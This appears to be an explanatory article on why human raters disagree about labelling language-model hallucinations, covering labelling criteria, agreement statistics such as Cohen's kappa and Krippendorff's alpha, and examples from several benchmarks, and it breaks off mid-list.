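# Why human raters disagree about language model errors: expertise, expectations and disputed "hallucination" labels

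## How a model's output gets labelled, and how agreement between raters is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. The text usually reads fluently whether or not it is true, so developers and researchers ask people to mark the mistakes in samples of it. These people are called raters, annotators, labellers or evaluators. Their marks are used to calculate published error rates and to train and test software that looks for errors automatically. But two raters reading the same text often disagree about whether it contains an error at all.

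Much of the disagreement concerns "hallucination", a label for fluent output that is false or unsupported. Output is faithful if a given source or reference answer supports everything in it, and factually correct if nothing in it is false about the world. A summary that correctly names a minister whom the article left unnamed is factually correct but unfaithful, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on the criterion.

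### From one output to an error rate

Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *FFE-HALLU*, tested language models on Persian idioms and proverbs. In one task, the model receives a meaning and must supply an existing expression for it. For "someone who considers themselves superior to others", one model gave a phrase that translates as "a mouse in a haystack", which is not a Persian idiom. The expected answer compares the person to a thread spun separately from the rest.

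Before that phrase can become part of a percentage, someone has to decide what counts as one item. This is easy here because the whole answer is a single expression, but longer outputs leave more choice. In *HALAS* (2026), a dataset of errors made by speech-recognition systems, raters mark individual words and phrases. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians judged 12,999 sentences from model-written clinical notes and found a hallucination rate of 1.47%. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, the item is the entire response, and one false claim is enough to label it a hallucination even if the main conclusion is right. A claim is the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself. The choice of unit can change the published rate several-fold. If 2% of claims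 are false and the errors are independent, a response with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, so the error rate for the same text could be reported as either 2% or 18%.

The raters also need a criterion, and a rater who moved between projects could follow each one's instructions perfectly and still use "hallucination" for different things. Hosseini and colleagues gave their raters three labels: correct, incorrect (a real idiom with the wrong meaning) and hallucinated (a literal phrase or an invented idiom). The mouse in the haystack counts as hallucinated. Another answer used a real idiom, "to break a vow", for the meaning of firmly resolving not to repeat a mistake. It counted only as incorrect, although it says nearly the opposite of what was wanted. In *HALAS*, a hallucination is a stretch of transcript with no phonetic counterpart in the recording. In *Halluscoring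 2026*, it is a claim that is factually incorrect, fabricated, unsupported, misleading or inconsistent with the context.

The rater then has to check the item against a source or their own knowledge. The speech raters play the recording again. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) had raters judge the factual correctness of 900 question–answer pairs by a "reference-first" procedure, which starts from the answer supplied with the question. The Persian raters relied on their own command of the language, since fact-checking against outside sources is unreliable for idioms. Relying on memory is quick and sometimes the only option, but the labels will not include errors that the rater does not recognise.

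When two or more raters label the same items, a benchmark needs a way to settle on reference labels, the final set treated as correct. On the idiom benchmark, a third rater resolved disagreements. In *Halluscoring 2026*, unclear or disputed items went back to the expert for that domain. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* took its reference labels from one primary rater, who labelled all 900 pairs, and used a second rater's labels only to measure reliability and support quality control. *HAD* (2025), which built a test set of deliberately inserted hallucinations, kept an item only when both raters agreed that it met the requirements. Each of these methods is defensible, though *HAD*'s removes the items on which raters disagree.

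Readers see a figure such as 20.5%, the share of GPT-4.1's answers that Hosseini and colleagues report as hallucinated when the model worked from human-written meanings. That figure depends on the unit, the criterion, the evidence and the method of combining labels. Often an agreement statistic is the only sign of how much the raters differed.

### Who the raters are

For a long time the typical rater was a crowd worker, someone who takes on small paid tasks through an online platform, but that has changed. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. Crowd workers did 46.7% of the tasks in papers from 2018–2021 and 25.0% in papers from 2022–2025. The share done by other specified groups, such as students, subject experts and hired assistants, rose from 32.2% to 53.1%, and the share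 done by the papers' own authors rose from 6.7% to 10.5%. The share of tasks whose raters had specialised knowledge roughly doubled, from 19.2% to 37.2%.

The direction of the change is probably right, but the exact figures are unreliable. A language model extracted them from the papers, and when two people read the same paper to determine where its raters came from, they gave the same answer only 66.2% of the time. The audit also covers language-processing work in general, with no separate count for hallucination studies.

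Hallucination projects use the whole range of raters. The raters in *HAD* were its authors, who know the error definitions better than anyone they could hire. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, used two native speakers per language, each with at least a bachelor's degree, and trained them beforehand. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), on medical hallucinations, drew its first-pass ratings (the judgements made before anyone has pointed out possible errors) from medical students, medical experts and AI researchers. It then recruited 21 medical experts through the online platform Prolific for adjudication, the later review of those judgements. An expert rater here is someone trained in the subject of the output. A rater can have that training without being trained in the rating task, and vice versa.

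Readers often cannot tell how labels were produced or how far the raters agreed. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that rater training was reported for only 21.0% of the tasks from 2022–2025. No agreement measure was reported for 58.0%, and no procedure for resolving disagreements for 75.6%, although some of those tasks had only one rater per item and so had no disagreements to resolve. Unfortunately, papers that use raters to evaluate model output, which are the ones that publish error rates, documented less than papers that use raters to build datasets.

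### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

The obvious way to measure agreement is to count how often two raters give the same label. The trouble is that they will sometimes match by luck, and if one label is very common they will match by luck most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

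The denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that two raters could achieve, and the numerator is how much they did achieve. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. For each label, the probability that both raters would choose it by chance is the share of items to which the first rater gave it multiplied by the share to which the second rater gave it. The sum of these products is the chance agreement.

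Suppose two raters judge 100 sentences, and each rater flags each sentence as an error or passes it. The table shows two ways they could agree on 92 of them.

| | Few flags | Many flags |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences each rater flags | 5 | 50 |
| Flagged by both | 1 | 46 |
| Flagged by only one | 8 | 8 |
| Passed by both | 91 | 46 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
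| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |

When each rater flags 5 sentences, the probability that both flag a given sentence by chance is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the probability that both pass it is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.905, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. When each flags 50, chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84. Kappa is lower in the left-hand column because a sentence flagged by one rater has only a one-in-five chance of being flagged by the other, compared with 46 in 50 in the right-hand column.

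Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, so on a scale from 1 to 5 it ignores how far apart two scores are. Weighted kappa counts close scores as partial agreement. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the two scores.

Kappa in Cohen's form handles exactly two raters who have both labelled everything. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, drops both restrictions and works from disagreement instead:

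alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between labels that different raters gave to the same item. For simple categories, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. For ordered scales or measurements, it grows with the gap between the labels. Expected disagreement is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of item or rater. If labels for the same item differ as much on average as labels drawn at random, the ratio of observed to expected disagreement is 1 and alpha is 0. Alpha can still be calculated when some ratings are missing, because it uses whatever pairs of labels exist.

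For two raters with complete categorical data, alpha is nearly equivalent to Cohen's kappa, though *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes the two as mathematically equivalent. Alpha includes a small correction for sample size, which gives 0.162 instead of 0.158 for the left-hand column above. It also pools the raters' flagging rates, whereas kappa uses each rater's own rate. If one rater flags 5 sentences and the other flags those 5 plus 15 more, kappa is about 0.35 and alpha about 0.32, because alpha does not adjust for one rater being stricter than the other. The difference is rarely large enough to change a conclusion.

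### What rare errors do to the numbers

A low kappa alongside high percentage agreement is a common pattern called the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces it to data dominated by one outcome or to a rater who strongly favours one label. Both can occur in hallucination studies.

In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five public chatbots 22 patient questions about vascular disease and surgery. Two vascular surgeons, each with more than ten years of clinical experience, scored the 110 answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with medical guidelines, and a senior surgeon then settled the final scores. In the end, 107 answers received the top score. The two surgeons had initially given identical scores to 98.2% of the answers, but their weighted kappa was only 0.49, with a 95% confidence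 interval from just below 0 to 1.

The figures are consistent with each surgeon marking down two answers, only one of which was on both lists. Kappa therefore depends on very few verdicts. If one surgeon had passed the answer that only they marked down, kappa would have been about 0.66. If that surgeon had instead passed the shared answer, kappa would have been slightly below zero. The interval covers nearly every possible value because the surgeons marked down only three of the 110 answers between them, too few to show how well they agree on errors.

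The same two surgeons also rated the answers on other scales. On a five-point scale of general quality, they agreed exactly on 93.6% of answers, with a weighted kappa of 0.83. On a checklist of visible authorship and sourcing, exact agreement was lower, at 89.1%, but weighted kappa was higher, at 0.90. Kappa was higher partly because the answers spread over more scores and partly because the weighting gave credit for near misses.

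The Persian idiom benchmark shows that the effect also occurs when errors are common and correct answers are rare. In its translation task, models had to give a Persian equivalent for an English idiom, and two native speakers labelled each answer.

| Model | Hallucinated answers | Rater agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25.0% | 90.2% | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.0% | 91.2% | 0.84 |
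| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.0% | 92.2% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.0% | 88.1% | 0.77 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.0% | 89.1% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.0% | 95.9% | 0.58 |

The raters had their highest percentage agreement on Qwen3-235B but their lowest kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Two people who labelled 94% of the answers "hallucinated" at random would both choose that label 88% of the time, so agreement could rise only slightly above chance. For GPT-4.1, whose answers were spread across all three labels, chance agreement is only about 50%.

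Hosseini and colleagues attribute the high percentage agreement for Qwen to clear fabrications being easy to spot, and add that stronger models produce more borderline cases. This is plausible for Qwen, but it doesn't fit the rest of the table: raters agreed less often on Gemma3-27B and DeepSeek-V3 than on GPT-4.1, which hallucinated far less. When the task was to find an idiom from its meaning, Qwen again had the highest agreement (94.0%) and the lowest kappa (0.58). These figures are puzzling, because only about 70% of Qwen's answers in that task were hallucinations, and at that proportion 94% agreement should produce a kappa near 0.87. The translation figures are therefore a safer example of high agreement with a low kappa.

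In more extreme cases, kappa falls to zero or below. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text extraction, raters gave identical scores for one quality of the summaries 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of exactly 0.000 for sets of items in which one rater gave every item the same label. If one rater passes everything, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the share of items the other rater passes, so the numerator of kappa, which is the difference between them, is zero however carefully the other rater worked.

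Critics reasonably object that kappa can be misleading in such cases. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* argues that two raters may pass most items because they correctly recognise that most are fine, and that kappa does not account for this expertise. Its correction for chance assumes that raters guess all the time, which is a poor description of two surgeons reading medical advice. *Move Fast and Mend Things* therefore calls its own kappas deflated and reports a rival measure, Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement stays low when one label dominates.

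But AC1 has the opposite weakness. It is about 0.91 for the raters in the worked example who flag 5 sentences each and share only one. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case in which the raters agreed on only one of the two categories, yet AC1 stayed very close to the raw percentage while kappa was negative. A high AC1 can therefore mislead if the purpose is to learn whether raters find the same errors. In *Demo*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report that two language models labelling medical answers agreed 97.58% of the time on whether an answer recommended tests or specialists, with a kappa of 0.000. The researchers concluded that the models agreed on the common label but not on the exceptions.

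This second reading seems more useful for hallucinations, because the exceptions are the subject of the study. Still, no single coefficient can distinguish disagreement about errors from a shortage of errors to agree about. A paper can make that distinction by reporting the four counts in the worked example (both flagged, only the first rater flagged, only the second flagged, both passed), which take up one line. Researchers commonly attach verbal grades such as "moderate" or "substantial" to ranges of kappa, but these are a poor substitute for the counts, since the same grade means something different at a 2% error rate and at 50%. James also recommends a confidence interval, and the vascular study shows why.

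### Agreement is not correctness

Even a high kappa on a balanced set of items shows only that raters apply the labels consistently. For example, 10 of 100 sentences might be false, with four obvious errors and six that take specialist knowledge to detect. If two generalists each flag only the four obvious errors, they agree on all 100 sentences. Kappa is then 1, and the published error rate is 4% when the true rate is 10%. If a specialist who catches all ten errors replaces one of the generalists, agreement drops to 94% and kappa to about 0.55, although the labels as a whole are more accurate. Choosing raters by their agreement would therefore exclude the specialist.

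The generalists agree because they lack the same knowledge, and raters record "no error" when nothing looks wrong to them. Sensitivity (the share of real errors that a rater flags) and specificity (the share of correct items that a rater leaves unflagged) must therefore be calculated against an outside standard, which agreement between the raters cannot provide.

James warns that a homogeneous group of experts may agree closely while amplifying biases they share, and that tight deadlines can inflate agreement by pushing everyone towards the same superficial judgement. If raters follow the same out-of-date reference answer, they will also agree and be wrong. Language models used as raters have the same problem. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two models agreed closely on which answers were right, and they shared about two-thirds of their errors.

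Agreement also depends on the design of the task. The raters in *Halluverse-M^3* saw each altered text next to its original, and reached an average kappa of 0.83. That result is a poor guide to how well raters would agree when looking for unannounced errors in a single text. Agreement tends to fall as labels become finer. In *Halluscoring 2026*, kappa was 0.92 for whether a response was hallucinated, 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the narrow type. The human raters in *CulturalRiddles* agreed on scores, but their agreement on error types was only 0.41, mostly because the guideline did not settle matters such as the boundary between "hallucinated" and "right category, wrong entity". Low agreement of that kind comes from a fault in the instructions and is little evidence that either rater misread the answer.

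One fabricated proverb in the Persian benchmark is "the sun won't stay behind the clouds"; the real one has "moon" instead of "sun". Hosseini and colleagues report that only native speakers with strong cultural grounding could tell the subtler fabrications from genuine expressions. Two raters who had learned Persian as adults might well both label the fabricated proverb genuine, and their agreement would count in favour of that incorrect label.

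## What raters are told to count as a hallucination

Two raters who know the same facts about an answer may still label it differently if one judges faithfulness and the other judges factual correctness.

### Faithfulness and factual correctness as formulas

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* contains a formula for each criterion. Each formula takes an answer a and a set R of reference answers, and equals 1 if the answer is a hallucination and 0 if it is not:

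y_faith(a, R) = 1{∃c ∈ claims(a): R ⊭ c}

y_fact(a, R) = 1{∃c ∈ claims(a): R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c))}

In the formula, c is a claim, ∃ means "there is at least one", ⊨ means "supports", ⊭ means "does not support", and ¬, ∨ and ∧ mean "not", "or" and "and". An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains at least one claim the reference does not support. It fails on factual correctness if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference, or a specific, checkable detail (a date, a name, a number) that is untrue. "True" in the formula means that a rater following the study's procedure judged the claim to be true.

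Lack of support is a weaker condition than contradiction. For example, the one-word reference "Paris" neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the city lies on the Seine. The table applies both formulas to the question "What is the capital of France?"

| Case | Example answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer alone | Paris | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer with a false detail | Paris, founded in 1887 | 1 | 1 |
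| Wrong answer | Lyon | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer with a true detail missing from the reference | Paris, on the Seine | 1 | 0 |

The criteria differ only on how to treat the mention of the Seine. Answers that add detail to the reference answer are common, because the reference answers in many question datasets are only a word or two long and language models tend to reply in sentences.

If the reference is correct, it can't support a false claim, so any answer that fails on factual correctness also fails on faithfulness. Other answers fail only on faithfulness. If raters apply both criteria perfectly to the same answers, the hallucination rate will therefore be at least as high under faithfulness as under factual correctness.

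This fails when the reference is wrong. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model-written summaries with human labels, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary containing "water is odorless" is unfaithful to that passage, although the claim is true. The factual-correctness formula also gives 1 here because the claim contradicts the reference, so its result is only as factual as the reference. The formula would probably also let "Paris, a sleepy little town" pass, because the false part is too vague to be a checkable detail.

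### Changing only the criterion

The 900 question–answer pairs in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* show how much it matters what raters count as a hallucination. Three small open models from 2024 each answered the same 300 questions from three public datasets. The primary rater judged factual correctness and labelled 401 of the answers (44.6%) as hallucinations. A second rater checked 300 answers and gave the same label to 271 (kappa 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.88).

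The researchers then had GPT-5-mini label all 900 answers under four prompts. Two prompts defined a hallucination by faithfulness and two by factual correctness. For each criterion, one prompt was short and the other laid out the decision as a series of questions, so the researchers could separate the effect of the criterion from that of more elaborate instructions. They also ran a program trained to decide whether one text follows from another, which comes close to applying the faithfulness formula literally. In the counts below, an error is a label that differs from the primary rater's.

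| Labeller | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) | Resulting hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, factual correctness, short prompt | 60 | 67 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, factual correctness, long prompt | 56 | 60 | 44.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness, short prompt | 266 | 13 | 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness, long prompt | 317 | 15 | 78.1% |
| Text-entailment program | 468 | 6 | 95.9% |

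With the short prompts, changing the criterion moved the rate from 44% to 73% and changed the label on 29.6% of the answers. Replacing the short factual-correctness prompt with the long one changed only 4.3% of labels. Agreement with the human rater also varied more with the criterion than with prompt length. Kappa was 0.71 and 0.74 for the factual-correctness prompts, and 0.41 and 0.31 for the faithfulness prompts. The longer faithfulness prompt lowered agreement, presumably because it led the model to apply the unintended criterion more consistently.

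The change affected other models by very different amounts. GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 correct answers under the short faithfulness prompt and 76 under the long factual-correctness prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 84 to 54. The small model Llama-3-8B made the opposite error under the factual-correctness prompt, missing 260 of the 401 hallucinations, so a correct definition does not guarantee good labels.

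An "error" here is a disagreement with a rater who was judging factual correctness, so these numbers don't show that Claude was the better judge under the faithfulness prompt. Nobody labelled the answers by hand for faithfulness. The prompt defined any unsupported claim as a hallucination and ruled out outside knowledge, so many of GPT-5.4's 381 flags may well be right by that definition.

A further test suggests that added detail causes much of the gap. When the researchers removed the elaborations from a set of answers and repeated the labelling under the faithfulness prompt, the share of correct answers flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Forty-five correct answers went from flagged to passed, and four went the other way. These figures fit a set of 138 correct answers, of which the model flagged 73 before the cuts and 32 after. Those 32 need another explanation, such as wording that the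 model failed to match to the reference.

Faithfulness is still a reasonable criterion for some tasks. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract usually doesn't want general statements about contract law, even true ones. Problems arise when researchers judge whether answers are true by comparing them with a two-word reference. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* lists several well-known detection methods whose developers labelled answers by their word overlap with the reference. Some required an overlap score of 0.5, while one accepted 0.3. A detector that scores well on such labels has learned to predict whether an answer resembles a short reference, which is related to whether the answer is true but isn't the same thing.

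### Definitions in published evaluations

Human raters face the same ambiguity, often with less guidance than the models had. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from papers published at the main language-processing venues between 2019 and 2024. They found that definitions vary along three axes:

- Grounding: whether the output has to agree with its input, with outside knowledge or with itself.
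- Verifiability: whether a statement has to contradict that standard, or whether it is enough that nobody can verify it.
- Granularity: whether raters give a yes-or-no label or choose between several types of error.

Even with only two options for granularity, there are twelve possible definitions. The two formulas above differ on both grounding and verifiability, which is one reason a phrase like "unsupported or incorrect" does so little to specify which definition raters should use.

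Most of the evaluations compared the output with its input. Only seven used outside knowledge, and for 11 the surveyors could not tell what the standard was. The preference for faithfulness partly reflects the tasks, since 31 of the 64 evaluations were of summaries. The standard varied most for question answering, where a true answer may go beyond any text supplied.

Some definitions would produce opposite labels for the same text. One medical evaluation counted both missing and incorrect information as hallucinations if it could lead to treatment errors after a patient left hospital, but many other definitions treat omissions as a separate problem. Another separated major from minor errors by whether a newspaper would have to print a correction. A third assigned a score of 1 "even if there is one stuff that is not correct" and gave gibberish the same score. Raters could apply this rule quickly,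 but readers of the resulting error rate couldn't tell falsehoods from nonsense.

Papers often leave out the information that a reader would need to notice such differences.

| Missing information | Evaluations (of 64) |
|---|---|
| Definition of hallucination | 5 |
| Guidelines for raters | 18 |
| Who the raters were | 12 or 14 |
| Raters' qualifications | 19 |
| Agreement between raters | 20 or 27 |
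| Quality checks, such as training or a pilot | 41 or 42 |

The table gives two numbers where the survey's chart and text differ. For agreement, the difference may come from papers that named a measure but gave no result. Guidelines were available for 46 evaluations, but only six included examples. This is unfortunate because a short example such as "Paris, on the Seine" would settle a question that a paragraph of definition can leave open.

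Schmidtová and colleagues classed agreement as high in 20 of the 37 evaluations that reported it, medium in 15 and low in only two. They suspect that some researchers with low agreement chose not to report it. That seems likely because the task is so subjective, though the survey cannot show it directly. The survey has no agreement figure of its own because one author read each paper, though two later rechecked all the entries. Its sample came from the papers that mentioned hallucination and human evaluation most often, so the counts are a better guide to dedicated studies than to papers that include a quick human check.

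### True additions and borderline cases

A yes-or-no label forces raters to put "Paris, on the Seine" in the same category as either "Paris" or "Lyon". Bao and colleagues tried to avoid this by adding labels. They had ten models summarise the same passages, and 11 raters, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect stretches of text. The criterion was faithfulness to the passage, and a marked stretch could receive one of three labels:

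- Unwanted: a clear hallucination that either contradicts the passage, or is neither supported by the passage nor true.
- Benign: a clear hallucination that world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports, so that a reader would accept or even welcome it.
- Questionable: not clearly a hallucination, so that different people may classify it differently.

The "benign" label covers the case on which the two formulas disagree. It lets a rater record that a statement is both missing from the source and true, which a single "hallucination" label cannot do. Some statements are still hard to label. In the researchers' example, "Water is odorless" contradicts the passage, which suggests "unwanted", but world knowledge supports it, which suggests "benign". The rater has to decide whether a reader would welcome the correction, and readers presumably differ.

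The researchers then gave each summary the most serious label that a rater had given to any part of it. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the choice between consistent and unwanted summaries. It was 0.68 when the researchers counted benign summaries as consistent, and 0.58 when they also treated questionable summaries as a separate category. All three figures measure agreement after the raters had discussed their disagreements.

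Any finer scale would probably produce some of this decline. The definition of "questionable" adds another problem, because a rater who chooses it is predicting that other raters will disagree. Someone who is sure that a sentence is a hallucination has no reason to call it questionable, even if another rater is equally sure that it isn't. The label therefore records disputes that raters can foresee but will miss those in which both sides feel certain.

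The treatment of grey areas also changes which models look best. The table shows five of the ten models, with their rank in brackets. The models date from 2024, and the percentages don't measure current ones.

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1) | 52% (1) | 66% (joint 2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% (2) | 54% (2) | 62% (1) |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 49% (4) | 62% (5) | 84% (joint 7) |
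| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 52% (5) | 59% (4) | 66% (joint 2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% (9) | 75% (8) | 84% (joint 7) |

Claude-3.5-Sonnet fell from fourth place to joint seventh when benign additions were counted as hallucinations. It tied with Qwen2.5-7B under the strictest standard, although the two differed by 21 percentage points on unwanted hallucinations. A hospital that wants discharge summaries to contain only what is in the notes might reasonably treat the two models as equally bad, but someone who wants a readable summary with some background would strongly prefer Claude.

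Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The percentages are consistent with 61 summaries per model, so one summary changes a rate by 1.6 points, and GPT-4o's lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo on unwanted hallucinations is only three summaries. The researchers also chose passages for which automatic detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, so the rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary text. Claude-3.5-Sonnet's fall in rank deserves more weight, because it comes from 13 summaries whose most serious label was benign, and all the models summarised the same passages.

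### Two defensible readings of "cigarette"

Extra labels help only if raters agree on what the output means. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes SHROOM, a competition in detecting hallucinations. Five raters labelled each of 4,000 short outputs, which were dictionary definitions, translations and paraphrases. The organisers recruited the raters through Prolific and required only that they were fluent in English and had not taken part in the pilot. Raters answered yes or no to whether each output contained only information that the reference supported.

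In one item, a model had to define "j" as used in the sentence "I stepped outside to smoke myself a j". The reference definition was "a marijuana cigarette", and the model answered "a cigarette". Three of the five raters called this answer a hallucination.

Both verdicts are defensible. If "cigarette" covers anything smokable in a paper tube, the model's answer is true but less specific than the reference, and it passes because the organisers had told raters not to mark an output merely for containing less information. If "cigarette" means a tobacco cigarette unless someone specifies otherwise, the answer names the wrong substance and fails. The raters may agree completely about what a joint is, what the reference means and what a hallucination is, and still disagree about what the answer means. The official label followed the majority, "hallucination", but would have changed if one person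 had read the word more broadly.

Raters split three to two on 29–32% of the items, depending on the part of the dataset. Mickus and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a matter of degree and that speakers have different opinions about it. They also note that a larger group of raters might have produced clearer majorities.

Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. If every item had one obvious answer and raters erred only at random, each rater would have to mislabel roughly 22% of all items to produce splits on about 30% of them. The organisers also reviewed 200 labels from ten raters, including the five fastest, and found an understandable reason for each. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a reviewer can usually think of some reason for either of the two possible labels.

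The instructions probably contributed to the disagreement. They introduced the task as judging truthfulness and described hallucinations as outputs "not supported by the facts". They then asked raters to mark whatever "the provided reference" did not support, and ended by defining a hallucination as an output more specific than it should be. These descriptions are not equivalent. If the reference is "Paris", then "Paris, on the Seine" fits the facts but goes beyond the reference, while "Lyon" is false but no more specific than the reference. Raters who remembered the opening description would have applied a different rule from those who remembered the closing one.

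The individual labels, available in a copy of the data on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, show that raters disagreed for quite different reasons. For "ks" in "We drove 15 ks", the model defined the word as an abbreviation of "kilometre" and marked it as Australian and New Zealand usage, but the reference had no regional label. Three of the five raters flagged the answer. They were right to do so if the regional label goes beyond the reference, though a rater concerned with the facts could reasonably have passed it. For "rationalness", the model wrote "The quality of being rational", and the reference was "The quality or state of being rational", with a note that the word is archaic. Three raters flagged that too, and it is hard to see why, since the instructions allowed omissions.

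In all three examples, 60% of raters chose "hallucination", so the examples have the same majority label and the same soft label (the share of raters who chose each answer). But the disagreement comes from an ambiguous word in one case, what looks like a difference over the criterion in another, and a probable mistake in the last. The splits are therefore good evidence that raters disagree, but weaker evidence that hallucination itself comes in degrees.

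### Wrong answers given with stated uncertainty

A false answer counts as a hallucination under both criteria described so far, but not always in one of the two datasets behind *Halluscoring 2026*. Its raters labelled a false claim as a hallucination only if the model presented it as fact. If the wrong answer included expressions of uncertainty or hesitation, or an admission of missing knowledge, they recorded an error but not a hallucination.

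Under this rule, "The capital is Lyon" is a hallucination and "I'm not sure, but it may be Lyon" is not. The rule is sensible because readers who see the doubt can check the answer, while a confident falsehood gives them no reason to. But a model could lower its hallucination rate by hedging everything, without getting any more answers right, so a rate measured this way needs to be reported with an error rate.

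Other projects would label the hedged answer differently. In the long factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5-mini was told to check whether the main answer conflicts with the reference before considering uncertainty. If it followed the steps in order, it would probably label "it may be Lyon" a hallucination, but a plain "I am not sure" would pass because it makes no claim about the capital. The second dataset in *Halluscoring 2026* has no stated exception for doubt.

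Raters agreed closely within each dataset. Kappa ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 17 models in the dataset with the uncertainty rule, and was 0.92 in the other. A reader could not tell from these high figures that the label has two meanings. The figures also don't show that raters agree about how much hedging is enough, because they cover all answers, and most answers may contain no hedging.

The organisers combined the two datasets for training in one part of the competition, then tested the systems only on the dataset with the uncertainty rule. The winning system's score dropped from 94 during development to 77 in the final test, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The organisers attribute the general drop in scores to harder test questions, which they had chosen because they tended to provoke hallucinations. That probably explains much of the drop, but the change in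 the labelling rule could also have contributed, and the results do not show how much each did.

Another item from the competition shows that raters need a rule about the question as well as the answer. A model was asked what year the Syrian poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and it replied "In the year 1945". Qabbani did graduate in 1945, but from the University of Damascus. The item is labeled "hallucinated", which makes sense if the reply includes the premise of the question, but a rater who looked only at the words of the reply would find a correct date.

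### Which disputes are about words and which are about facts

One way to sort these cases is to have raters describe the answer without using the word "hallucination". They can say whether each claim is in the source, whether it is true and whether it is hedged. If their descriptions match but their labels differ, the dispute is about the word, and more evidence won't settle it. "Paris, on the Seine", a benign addition to a summary, an omission from a medical note and a hedged "Lyon" are all disputes of this kind. Someone has to choose a definition, and the choice should depend on how the error rate will be used.

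If the descriptions differ, the raters disagree about something they can check. For example, they can look up whether Paris was founded in 1887. Disputes about faithfulness can be just as factual. If one rater says that a contract contains a clause and another says that it doesn't, one of them has misread it. Faithfulness is therefore not necessarily a more subjective criterion than factual correctness.

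The cigarette example doesn't fit either description neatly. The raters disagree about what the model's own words mean, so no facts about joints or the reference will reconcile their descriptions. A dictionary or a rule for ambiguous words might help, but sometimes both readings will remain reasonable.

Across the 900 question–answer pairs, switching GPT-5-mini from one criterion to the other changed 29.6% of its labels, whereas two people using the same criterion disagreed on 9.7% of the answers they both labelled. This comparison is rough because it sets a model against people, and the very short references make the effect of the criterion unusually large, so the three-to-one ratio should not be expected elsewhere. Still, it suggests that a reader who finds two conflicting hallucination rates for similar answers should compare the definitions before questioning the raters.

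The two raters shared a definition but still disagreed on 29 of 300 answers. They disagreed on 6 of 102 answers to questions that require combining several facts, and on 14 of 99 answers to questions written to provoke common misconceptions. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, but it could also arise if raters sometimes hold the misconceptions themselves.

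## How a rater's knowledge changes which errors are found

Raters who share a definition can still label an answer differently because they know different things about its subject. Experts sometimes clearly find more errors than laypeople, as one would expect. But in *Beyond Majority Vote*, where AI researchers, medical students and medical professionals all checked chatbot answers to health questions, the medical professionals found the smallest share of the errors.

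### From a claim to a label

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) had three doctors assess ChatGPT's answers to 70 drug queries, nearly all from hospital doctors. One answer wrongly described tazobactam as a sedative and suggested that it might interact with hydromorphone, an opioid painkiller. Doctors give tazobactam with an antibiotic to stop bacteria from breaking the antibiotic down.

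To record this error, a rater has to complete five steps:

1. Notice that the answer makes a claim about what tazobactam is. The interaction is the main point, so it is easy to read past the premise.
2. Doubt the claim.
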